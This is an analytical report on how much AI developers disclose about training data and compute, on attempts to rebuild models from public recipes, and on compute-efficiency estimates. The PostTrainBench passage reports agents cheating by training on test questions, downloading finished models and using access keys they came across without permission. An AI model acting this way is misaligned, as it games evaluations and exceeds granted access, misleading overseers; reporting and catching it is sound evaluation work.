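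The total score is a poor guide to how much a company discloses about training, so the table shows the scores for data and compute separately, converted from percentages into points.

| Company and model | Total (of 100) | How it acquired data (of 12) | Properties of the data (of 5) | Compute (of 9) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
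| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all 13 | 41 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Anthropic scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek overall, but DeepSeek earned seven points for data and compute, while Anthropic earned three. Companies averaged only 15 per cent of the available points for data properties, which cover the size of the data, its languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can inspect or rebuild it. They averaged 31 per cent for data acquisition and 26 per cent for compute. Most of the compute average comes from IBM and Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, which both got full marks. The other 11 companies averaged about 12 per cent for compute.

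The indicators also differ in how much they would help someone trying to copy a model. Nine companies earned a point by naming the owner of the chips they trained on. Disclosing training compute was also worth one point, but only IBM and Writer disclosed it. A company could usually earn a point even when a contract prevented disclosure, if it explained the restriction. So full marks don't guarantee that outsiders could repeat the training.

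Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies that have spent heavily on computing may see it as an advantage worth hiding. The models with the highest estimated training compute tend to come from developers that disclose the least. Business customers may encourage disclosure because they want to know what they are building on, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. IBM published an estimate that an 8-billion-parameter Granite model had cost $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for searching for good settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. This is a small model, but the breakdown shows that the cost of a final run can reveal little about the cost of learning how to do it.

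There appears to be no 2026 edition, and the journal version (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) covers models that were current in May 2025. It excludes non-profits and universities by design, and it omits companies that declined to take part, such as Microsoft and Nvidia. One company said it didn't regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

### Open weights without the recipe

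The five open-weight developers in the Index scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, averaged 30, below the closed developers' average of about 35. The three did better on the model itself, partly because anyone who releases weights has to release the architecture. But a developer can release weights without explaining where the data came from or which experiments failed.

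Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for. The Initiative is a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its AI definition, published in 2024, asks for enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but doesn't require every document in the dataset. Mozilla's finding is limited to prominent releases. A few developers do provide this information, and Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing weights, data and training code.

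Licences add to the confusion, because an open-source licence sets out what users may do with the files they receive but doesn't oblige the developer to supply the missing ones. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence that the Initiative approves. Even Sapkota and colleagues, who wrote their paper to separate open-source from open-weight models, use Meta's Llama as an example of both.

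Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) rate models on 15 features in their European Open Source AI Index, rather than giving each a single yes-or-no label. The index's August 2026 list appears to run from most to least open. Academic and non-profit models, including Olmo 3 and the Swiss Apertus, are near the top. DeepSeek R1 is in the middle, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Llama 4 are lower, and Alibaba's Qwen and xAI's Grok 2 are close to the bottom. IBM's Granite is below DeepSeek R1, despite IBM's 95 points in the American index. The two projects assessed different versions of Granite and different features, so a high rank in one doesn't guarantee a high rank in the other.

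### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI now describes its training data in a standard form that EU law requires. In the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI selects "more than 10 trillion" tokens of text, the highest of three bands. The 22 trillion tokens behind the largest K2-Horizon run and the 30 trillion behind MAI-Thinking-1 would both fall in that band. OpenAI also selects the bands for more than 1 billion images and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video.

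The only public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl. When asked to summarise the most relevant websites it crawled, it lists categories such as patent repositories, legal resources and community sites. When asked whether it had licensed data commercially, it ticks "Other" and refers to broad partnerships. It is more specific about synthetic data, for which it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with specialised models of its own and from third parties that it doesn't name. It also trained on conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings, and paid professionals to produce examples of office work. It doesn't say how much data came from each source, although it did for GPT-3.

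OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, but nobody can calculate the training compute from that without also knowing how long and how efficiently the chips ran. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that other models played a significant role in supervising the training, a first for the company. In its safety overview, OpenAI says it improved the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) through changes that ranged from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. A competitor could learn from this where to look, but not much more.

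Anthropic discloses much the same things as OpenAI. In the 2025 Index the two companies received the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic satisfied all but two of those that OpenAI did. Its 46 points came largely from disclosures about the finished product, such as an analysis of a million conversations with Claude, and it earned none for compute. It has since begun to file EU data summaries. Maynard, a blogger who compares these filings, found in July 2026 that Anthropic was still describing its data in ordinary prose instead of using the standard form. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports that by August Anthropic had filed separate summaries for models in the same family, and that these often showed important differences.

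Reuters reported in October 2026, citing two people who knew of the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought strict control over what outside safety reviewers could publish. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, the companies mainly worried that reviewers working inside the laboratories might take trade secrets to rivals. The proposals included having company staff watch the reviewers and barring reviewers from working at two laboratories at once. Such precautions make the most sense if people can leave with valuable know-how in their heads.

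Anthropic replied that reviewers it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms. A month earlier, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had said that reviewers should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and reviewers can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

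Google discloses much more about Gemma, its family of open-weight models, than about Gemini. In the 2025 Index, it earned no points for information about the Gemini 2.5 model itself, such as its size and architecture, whereas anyone can inspect Gemma's architecture. According to Maynard, Google answers only three of the EU form's six questions about data sources. A blank may mean that Google didn't use a source or that it would rather not say. The AI Accountability Lab criticises Google for filing one document for a whole family of models even where their training differs considerably.

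The same group gives each summary two letter grades in its *GPAI Training Transparency* table. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 5.5 both received C+ and D+, and Gemini 3 Pro received C+ and C. These summaries are an improvement on late 2025, when OpenAI and Google gave only very brief descriptions in the documents accompanying their models, as Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. But a developer can complete the form honestly without giving the proportions of its data mixture, which are among the more useful facts for someone training a model.

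### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta has reduced its disclosure more than any other large American company. Its 2024 report on Llama 3 gave data proportions and counts of hardware failures, but a year later its Index score had roughly halved. Among the six companies that Stanford's team scored in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025. It still disclosed some things its rivals withheld. For Llama 4, it published the size of the dataset and estimated that training emitted 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gases, the only environmental figure from any of the big American technology companies in the Index. It has since filed an EU data summary for a newer model, Muse Spark.

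Microsoft, by contrast, declined to take part in the 2025 Index but published a long report on MAI-Thinking-1 a year later. The Index therefore doesn't cover that report, which is now the most detailed account from a large closed developer. Microsoft withholds its full list of datasets, citing privacy, law, safety and competition, which are nearly all the reasons other developers give. Maynard notes that Microsoft sometimes answers yes-or-no questions in its EU summaries with paragraphs of prose, which makes the summaries harder to compare with those of other developers.

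xAI discloses very little about training. Its single point for compute in the 2025 Index was for saying that it used its own cluster of chips. It has released the weights of Grok 2, but that hardly improved its standing, given the model's place near the bottom of the European list. It has also filed an EU summary for the newer Grok 4.5, which received two Cs from the AI Accountability Lab. A closed developer can evidently publish much more than this without giving up its business, as Microsoft has done, so secrecy on xAI's scale looks like a choice and not a necessity.

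### The main Chinese developers

The leading Chinese developers typically release weights and describe their architecture and engineering, but withhold the data. DeepSeek discloses the most about computing. In the 2025 Index it earned points for disclosing how long R1's final training run took, which hardware it used, who owned the chips and how DeepSeek divided them internally. It gave the size of its dataset, but nothing that would let an outsider rebuild it. Alibaba's disclosures are almost a subset of DeepSeek's. The two companies received the same score on 88 of the 100 indicators, and Alibaba disclosed enough where DeepSeek did not on only three. All three concern how the company supports its models and customers rather than how it trains its models.

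Moonshot followed the same pattern with Kimi K3. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, did not reply to the Index's researchers. Tencent has filed an EU summary for its Hy3 model, which received grades of C+ and C, slightly better than those for GPT-6 Astra.

Many people now depend on models with these gaps. Mozilla reported that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Their users can't check what text the models were trained on.

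### Non-profit and public developers

Organisations that don't depend on selling access to a model, such as the Allen Institute for AI, the K2 Team and the Swiss consortium behind Apertus, make the most complete disclosures. They include some companies, such as Hugging Face, which published the recipe for SmolLM3 and earns its money mainly from a platform for sharing models. The first entry on the European list is YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University in Beijing, so the Chinese companies' reticence about data doesn't extend to every Chinese developer. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* likewise finds that open-source developers are ahead of the large companies in describing their data.

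Developers who publish open recipes have less to withhold. The Apertus team used public datasets and, as Maynard notes, reports that it ran no web crawler, so it had no private crawl to protect. OpenAI has conversations from its own products, private data from business partners and the work of paid professionals. It couldn't simply publish all of this, because some of it contains personal information and some belongs to other people. Open recipes therefore leave out both the choices that closed developers have kept to themselves and kinds of data that a non-profit may never have had.

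## Can outsiders rebuild a model from the public recipe?

The most direct test of whether published knowledge is enough is to see what outsiders can build with it. They have matched old models at low cost several times, and they have matched small, recent models with help from larger ones. No outside team appears to have matched a frontier model by following a published recipe since 2019, when the computing for one cost about $50,000.

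### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. It published a paper on the method, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text with it. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger models, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI conceded in the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that some researchers had "the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results". It hoped to limit how many could do so at first, and to give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

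OpenAI then released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But nobody had yet published a model the size of the full GPT-2.

One of the replicators was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, who had never worked with transformers or with TPUs, Google's AI chips. His post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* reports that the project took him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 for cloud services. Google gave him free use of a TPU system more powerful than OpenAI's, and the training took about a week. He had to guess at details missing from OpenAI's paper. He wasn't sure how OpenAI had used dropout or changed the learning rate, and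 he assumed that it had joined documents end to end with a marker between them. He also replaced the optimiser because the original needed more memory than his chips had. His post links to samples of the model's writing but gives no test scores, so it is hard to tell how close he came. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July but changed his mind after discussions with other researchers, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

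Two master's students at Brown University, who also had no experience in language modelling, did publish their copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) puts the computing cost at about $50,000, which Google again covered. The students adapted the training code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and kept most of its settings. The Grover team had held back its largest models, as OpenAI had, but its code made GPT-2 easier to copy.

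The data took more guesswork. OpenAI said it had collected pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, but it gave few details of how it cleaned them. The students chose their own tools for extracting text and removing duplicates, and threw out any document shorter than 128 tokens. A sample of the data that OpenAI later published included documents of only 40 tokens. The students tried several times to reach the GPT-2 team with questions but couldn't. Even so, their model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text, was similar to GPT-2's on most test collections.

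OpenAI said it released the full GPT-2 model in November to complete its trial of staged release and to help people detect machine-written text, and because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already in circulation. OpenAI also acknowledged that motivated people could replicate language models without its help. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions.

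Withholding the weights did delay access, since at least six months passed before the public could download a model of that size. Some of the delay came from restraint rather than a lack of know-how. Leahy had a trained model and didn't release it, and Hugging Face also decided not to release a large GPT-2. The gaps in the paper made more work for the students, but they could fill them with reasonable guesses and another team's code, whereas paying for the chips would have been harder.

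### DeepSeek-R1

The 2025 reproductions of DeepSeek-R1 started from a different position, because anyone could already download the model, though not its training data or code. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these attempts, concludes that they reached comparable performance with similar procedures and open data. Some projects fine-tuned a model on worked reasoning and others used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so "comparable" covers quite different achievements.

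In its *Open R1* project, Hugging Face planned to reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, then repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero (an earlier model that learned to reason without worked examples), and finally take a base model through the whole training sequence. In May 2025 it announced that it had reproduced a distilled model. It has not reported on the project's page that it completed the two harder steps.

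To make the copy, Hugging Face collected 350,000 checked solutions in mathematics, coding and science written by R1. It then used them to fine-tune the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model that DeepSeek had used. According to Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, it chose the mix of subjects by following a method from another technical report, the one on Phi-4-reasoning. The published settings are for a single machine with eight H100 chips. The copy scored 52.7 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 51.3 for DeepSeek's version. It was also slightly ahead in science and coding, but on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 89.0 against 93.5.

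A gap of a point or two between the copy and the original means little, because two measurements of the same model can differ by more than that. When Hugging Face separately tested DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, the model scored 50.8 per cent, where DeepSeek had reported 55.5. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 63.0 instead of 70.0. The competition has only 30 problems, and DeepSeek hadn't said exactly how many answers it sampled for each test.

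The larger difficulty is that R1 supplied the training examples. Hugging Face showed that outsiders could repeat DeepSeek's distillation once they had R1, but not whether they could have made R1 themselves. In Hugging Face's most striking result, a 32-billion-parameter model beat R1 on problems from a programming olympiad, but that model had learned from R1's solutions to programming problems.

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is better evidence of whether outsiders can rebuild the reinforcement learning, because Microsoft built on DeepSeek's published method without such examples. DeepSeek's paper was evidently enough for a strong team to start from, but few outsiders have Microsoft's chips, data and staff.

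### Old models for less money

GPT-2 is now cheap enough to rebuild as a hobby. In May 2024, Andrej Karpathy's program llm.c could train the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison 2024). Karpathy then used nanochat to try to match the full model's score on CORE, which combines results from 22 tests. OpenAI's original training run took 168 hours on 32 TPUs and cost about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy beat GPT-2's score in just over three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, according to Karpathy's figures, reprinted in Willison (2026).

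In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy attributes the lower cost of training a GPT-2-level model to better chips, software, algorithms and data. By March, training took 2.02 hours and cost $48, according to his *nanochat*. The last reduction, from 2.76 hours, came from switching to a dataset that Nvidia had already curated and published, which cut training time by about a quarter.

Karpathy also had unusual personal help from Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's creators, whom he thanks for advice in his acknowledgements. According to Willison, the training examples for the chatbot stage at launch included 100,000 practice questions linked to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 8,000 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These should raise the chatbot's scores on those two tests, but they can't affect the CORE score, which Karpathy measures on the base model.

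Training a model at GPT-2's level with nanochat takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Karpathy says talking to the result is like talking to a kindergartener. Pretraining MAI-Thinking-1 took roughly 160,000 times as much computation.

The Puro-2B project, from August 2026, targeted more recent models. Its team of 11, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used 24 RTX 5090 gaming cards for ten days and then 96 of them for another three and a half. The resulting model cost about $4,400 and had a higher average score over 15 tests than Qwen2-1.5B, which Alibaba had released in 2024. A $6,900 version, which had twice as much training in the second phase and used the data in a better order, came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B.

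Luo and colleagues took much of this recipe from other people's publications, including the architecture from Alibaba's Qwen3, the design of their 8-bit arithmetic from DeepSeek-V3 and the optimiser from other researchers. Puro-2B is probably the clearest demonstration so far that public knowledge can produce a decent small model.

But an outsider would need more than $5,000 to get the same result, because that price covers only one run of the finished recipe. It leaves out data preparation, the experiments behind the recipe, failed runs, post-training and wages. It also assumes that each card costs $0.31 an hour. Nvidia's licence terms prevent a normal rental market for these cards, so the team calculated that rate by spreading its own hardware and electricity costs over five years. An H200, a data-centre chip, rents for about $4 an hour, though it is several times as fast.

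Making the cards work well together took expertise. The team modified Nvidia's drivers so that cards could exchange data directly, and one of these changes more than doubled the speed of communication between machines. Licence terms prevented the team from describing that change in detail, so even here a small part of the know-how stayed private. The recipe still works without the change, but more slowly.

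The choice of data complicates the comparison with Qwen too. Like the Olmo team, Luo and colleagues used small trial models, scored on skills such as mathematics, to help choose their data mixture. Alibaba may well have done something similar. Still, a team that knows which skills will be tested can match another model's average score without matching it on other skills. Some of the training text was also synthetic, so some of the new model's abilities may have come from earlier models.

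### How far reproduction has got

| Attempt | Target | Hardware and computing cost | Result | Help beyond the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy, 2019 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Free TPUs for a week, plus €600–800 | Working model, no test scores | Google's chips |
| Brown University, 2019 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | About $50,000 of cloud computing, donated | Similar perplexity on most collections | Grover's code and settings |
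| Open R1, 2025 | DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model | Settings for eight H100s, no cost given | Ahead on three tests, behind on one | 350,000 solutions by R1 |
| nanochat, March 2026 | GPT-2's CORE score | Eight H100s for two hours, $48 | 0.2571, against 0.2565 | Ready-made data, advice from Radford |
| Puro-2B, August 2026 | Qwen2-1.5B | 24, then 96, RTX 5090s, about $4,400 | Higher average on 15 tests | Ready-made data, a sponsor's cards |

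Of the successful rebuilds since 2019, only Open R1 matched a model that was still new, which DeepSeek had released four months earlier. The others matched models that were about two years old or older.

Larger open-recipe models are a harder test of public knowledge, because their developers aim to match current open-weight models. On some tasks, open-recipe models can compete with open-weight models of similar size. On a test of calling software functions, for example, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, scores 84 per cent and Google's slightly larger Gemma 3 scores 67. Olmo 3's results are harder to credit to public knowledge alone, because much of its fine-tuning data came from other models. The largest open-weight models have no open-recipe counterpart. Lambert lists GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both from the summer of 2026, among the key open-weight models, while his list of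 fully open models ends with Olmo 3 in November 2025. K2-Horizon has come out since, but its largest model, like Olmo 3, is far smaller than Kimi K3.

No outside team has matched the current frontier by following a public recipe. Nobody has published a complete recipe for a frontier model, so outsiders haven't been able to try one. A team that falls short today may lack chips, data, know-how or all three, and the result won't show which.

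It is just as difficult to separate out the effect of experience. The students who reproduced GPT-2 had none, which suggests that a novice could manage the methods of 2019. Later teams had much more. For instance, the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 team was building on two earlier versions of its own recipe and had little internal know-how left to acquire, according to an Interconnects article. The same article advises companies against trying to build state-of-the-art models above 7 billion parameters with fewer than 500 H100s. It predates the best AI agents, which might now make up for some missing experience but not for a lack of chips.

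### Can AI agents supply the missing skill?

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a job that a small post-training team might do. Each agent received one of four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and had one H100, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one of seven tests. It got no starter code, data or settings. The tests covered mathematics, science, coding, function calling, creative writing and health advice.

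In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Gemma model's programming, and its work was a fair sample of the practical skill that papers tend to leave out. It found a public dataset, wrote a training script and filtered out likely test questions. Its first attempt was only 38 per cent finished after almost six hours and hit a time limit, so it cut the data to a tenth and started again. Later it fixed a missing file that stopped the model from loading. The Gemma model went from solving none of the problems to solving 37 per cent, and the fees for using Claude came to $4.62.

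Base models trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026, averaged 23.2 per cent. Without training, they scored 7.5 per cent, or 18.1 per cent with a few worked examples in the prompt, so the agent's training added only about five points over prompting with examples. The developers' official post-trained versions scored 51.1 per cent.

Eight months later, the gap to the official versions had more than halved. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2 per cent for OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39.0 for its own system of cooperating agents. That system runs on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored 31.7 in an ordinary coding agent. The system's additions include a searchable library of more than 300 papers on training, from which a planning agent picks methods to try. In a separate test on the smallest base model, the system scored 37.8 with this planning and 32.5 without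 it. Agents apparently get more from published research when they look it up than when they rely on memory. The comparison doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better.

The results behind these averages vary widely by task. TrainExplorer's models scored 92 per cent on function calling, against 85 for the official models, but only 11 per cent on competition mathematics, against 29. An agent can also train a separate model for each test, while an official model has to be good at everything. Rank and colleagues caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of making one, and using access keys they had come across to generate data without permission. A separate AI judge looked for violations, and any run it caught received only the base model's score. Someone who relied on an agent to reproduce a model would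 need a similar check.

Other researchers are trying to train models to do post-training themselves. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a large supply of post-training tasks for agents to practise on, so that developers can train future models on records of the agents' attempts.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public pretraining contest. Contestants train a small model to a fixed level of error on eight H100s as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. The research organisation METR (2026) used the contest to compare AI agents with people. It estimates that the first 18 or so records cost about $200 of human labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed, because contestants were mostly importing known techniques, and that later records cost about $2,500 for the same gain. Original changes took roughly eight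 times as much effort as copied ones for the same gain. These are rough estimates, based partly on interviews with two contestants and partly on an AI model's reading of the code, but they suggest that a published idea can save a lot of labour.

METR started its agents from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and let them spend up to $10,000 each over five days, with 32 H100s for experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. At the estimated rate of human progress, spending $10,000 should make training about 4 per cent faster.

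METR also calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than an agent. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. If a 1 per cent gain costs $10,000 in human labour, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, so the figure depends heavily on an uncertain guess about labour costs. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the two agents' ideas good enough to accept and especially liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs".

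The speedrun is a harsh test of whether outsiders can rebuild a model, because the agents had to improve a program that skilled people had already spent two years refining. Someone following a public recipe mainly needs to carry out known methods. Older results on that kind of work come from PaperBench (2025), which tests whether agents can replicate research papers. METR interprets them as showing that agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

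All these tasks use far less compute than a large training run. An agent in PostTrainBench has ten chip-hours, and one attempt at the speedrun record uses about a fifth of a chip-hour. Microsoft's main run for MAI-Thinking-1 took around 4 million chip-hours, on faster chips. Small experiments can still lead to useful discoveries. Muon, an optimiser that many developers now use, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun. But an agent in the speedrun learns within minutes whether a change has worked. METR points out that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars before the effect of a change on a frontier model is clear. The tests also don't involve thousands of chips or the frequent hardware faults that come with them.

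Evidence from inside the laboratories is more favourable to agents, but harder to interpret. In a survey that Anthropic published with its Mythos Preview model, 4 out of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the software around it. Models also helped to supervise GPT-6 Astra's training at full scale, but the company already had private code, past runs and engineers that an outside team would not have.

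## How much computing power does unpublished know-how save?

Statistics can help separate the value of know-how from the value of chips. If two developers use the same training compute and one gets a better model, the compute factor is how many times more training compute the other would need to match it. A rich newcomer can overcome a factor of 2 by renting more chips, but hardly anyone could overcome a factor of 50 that way.

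The most systematic estimate comes from an MIT study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It found that some developers get much better performance than others from the same computing power, but the best models owe most of their performance to scale. The finding about scale depends heavily on a few doubtful figures for computing power.

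### A comparison of 809 models

Each model in the study has a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, and a figure for training compute, usually from the formula C = 6ND. Most of the models come from Hugging Face's public leaderboard for open-weight models. The researchers corrected the scores for lucky guesses and converted each score y into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), because a gain of five points is harder to achieve near the top of the scale than in the middle. They then fitted this equation:

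log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures progress that all developers share. It compares models from two later periods, October 2023 to June 2024 and July 2024 to March 2025, with those from the first year. The developer effect captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than their compute and date would predict, relative to a group of small developers. The remainder is particular to each model. Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.789, enough to lift a score from 50 to 69 per cent.

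Any effect can be turned into a compute factor M by asking how much extra compute would raise the score equally. That requires 0.789 × log₁₀(M) to equal the effect, so

M = 10^(effect ÷ 0.789)

The effect for the latest period is 0.692, and 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) is 7.5. A developer in the first year would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute as a developer in the last nine months to reach the same score. The whole gain had occurred by the middle period, whose effect is slightly higher, at 0.702. The same calculation gives a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek, whose effect is 0.282, and about 61 for Microsoft, whose effect is 1.407.

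| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2 |

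Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32 per cent of the variation in scores, developer effects for 14 per cent and shared progress for about 7. The equation leaves the other 47 per cent unexplained. Among models from the ten major developers, compute accounts for 45 per cent. The share for developer effects ranges from 14 to 34 per cent, depending on the set of models.

Models from the same company also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute and date, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a test of difficult school mathematics, it is 186 times as efficient. Some of this gap must come from specialisation, since a model tuned for mathematics will look very efficient on a mathematics test. But the gap also suggests that companies either can't reliably reproduce their own best work or don't try to.

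Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. They compare the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. By their figures, training compute rose almost 5,000-fold, which adds 2.9. Shared progress adds 0.7, and the difference between the two companies adds 0.3. These add up to much more than 2.5, so the remainder is negative, at −1.3. This means GPT-4.5 did much worse than the equation would predict for an OpenAI model of its size.

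Technique matters more for small models. Google's Flan-UL2 passed 15 per cent on the test with about 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with 10^21.4, a fiftieth as much, and shared progress and company technique contributed about equally to the saving. With small developers included, the saving is nearly 8,000-fold. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it on the larger model's outputs. Its compute figure covers only the retraining, which accounts for part of the saving.

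### Doubtful compute figures

The estimates are least precise for some of the most secretive developers. The standard error for OpenAI is almost as large as the estimated effect. A rough 95 per cent range for its compute factor runs from 0.2 to about 550, so OpenAI could be anywhere from five times less efficient than the small developers to hundreds of times more efficient. The ranges for Anthropic and xAI are about as wide.

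One cause is that these companies' models are so much larger than the small developers'. The 0.789 has a standard error of 0.192. Over a thousandfold difference in compute, an error of that size changes the predicted log-odds by 0.58, which is most of OpenAI's estimated advantage.

The ranking also depends on which models are in the sample, so it would be unwise to rank companies by their secrets on this evidence. Mertens and colleagues ran the equation again on the 61 major-developer models with the most compute. Microsoft is nearly six times as efficient as OpenAI in the full sample, but OpenAI is about three times as efficient as Microsoft among these larger models.

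The compute figures themselves are a bigger problem. The study gives 10^25.8 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. The formula produces that number if N is the model's total of 671 billion parameters, but V3 is a mixture of experts and uses only 37 billion for any one token. With the active parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighteenth as much. The higher figure makes DeepSeek's training look far less efficient than it was, so DeepSeek's compute factor of 2.3 is probably much too low.

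The mistake also affects the frontier result. Figures for the large closed models are outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. To check whether these estimates were driving the results, Mertens and colleagues removed all 16 models that relied on them, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model. They report that scale still dominates, but their published breakdown is inconsistent. It gives a total gain of 2.5 from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3, while its parts sum to 1.2 and the two models' scores imply 1.8. Using V3's active parameters, compute rose only about fourfold. If the 0.789 coefficient stays the same, that increase accounts for about 0.5 of the 1.8, or roughly a quarter.

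GPT-4.5's figure, 10^27.6 FLOP, also looks too high. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) convert compute into dollars using assumptions about chip speed and rental prices. Even with the highest chip utilisation and lowest price in their usual ranges, 10^27.6 FLOP would cost about $4.8 billion. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on all the final training runs behind its released models, including GPT-4.5. The compute figure and the spending figure are both outside estimates, and at least one must be wrong. An inflated compute figure would also help explain why GPT-4.5 did so much worse than the equation predicted.

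Even if GPT-4.5's compute were ten times lower, scale would still account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 gain. Scale therefore explains most of the progress from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, but perhaps only a quarter of the progress from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2 per cent. The range of 80 to 90 per cent is too narrow to describe the frontier in general.

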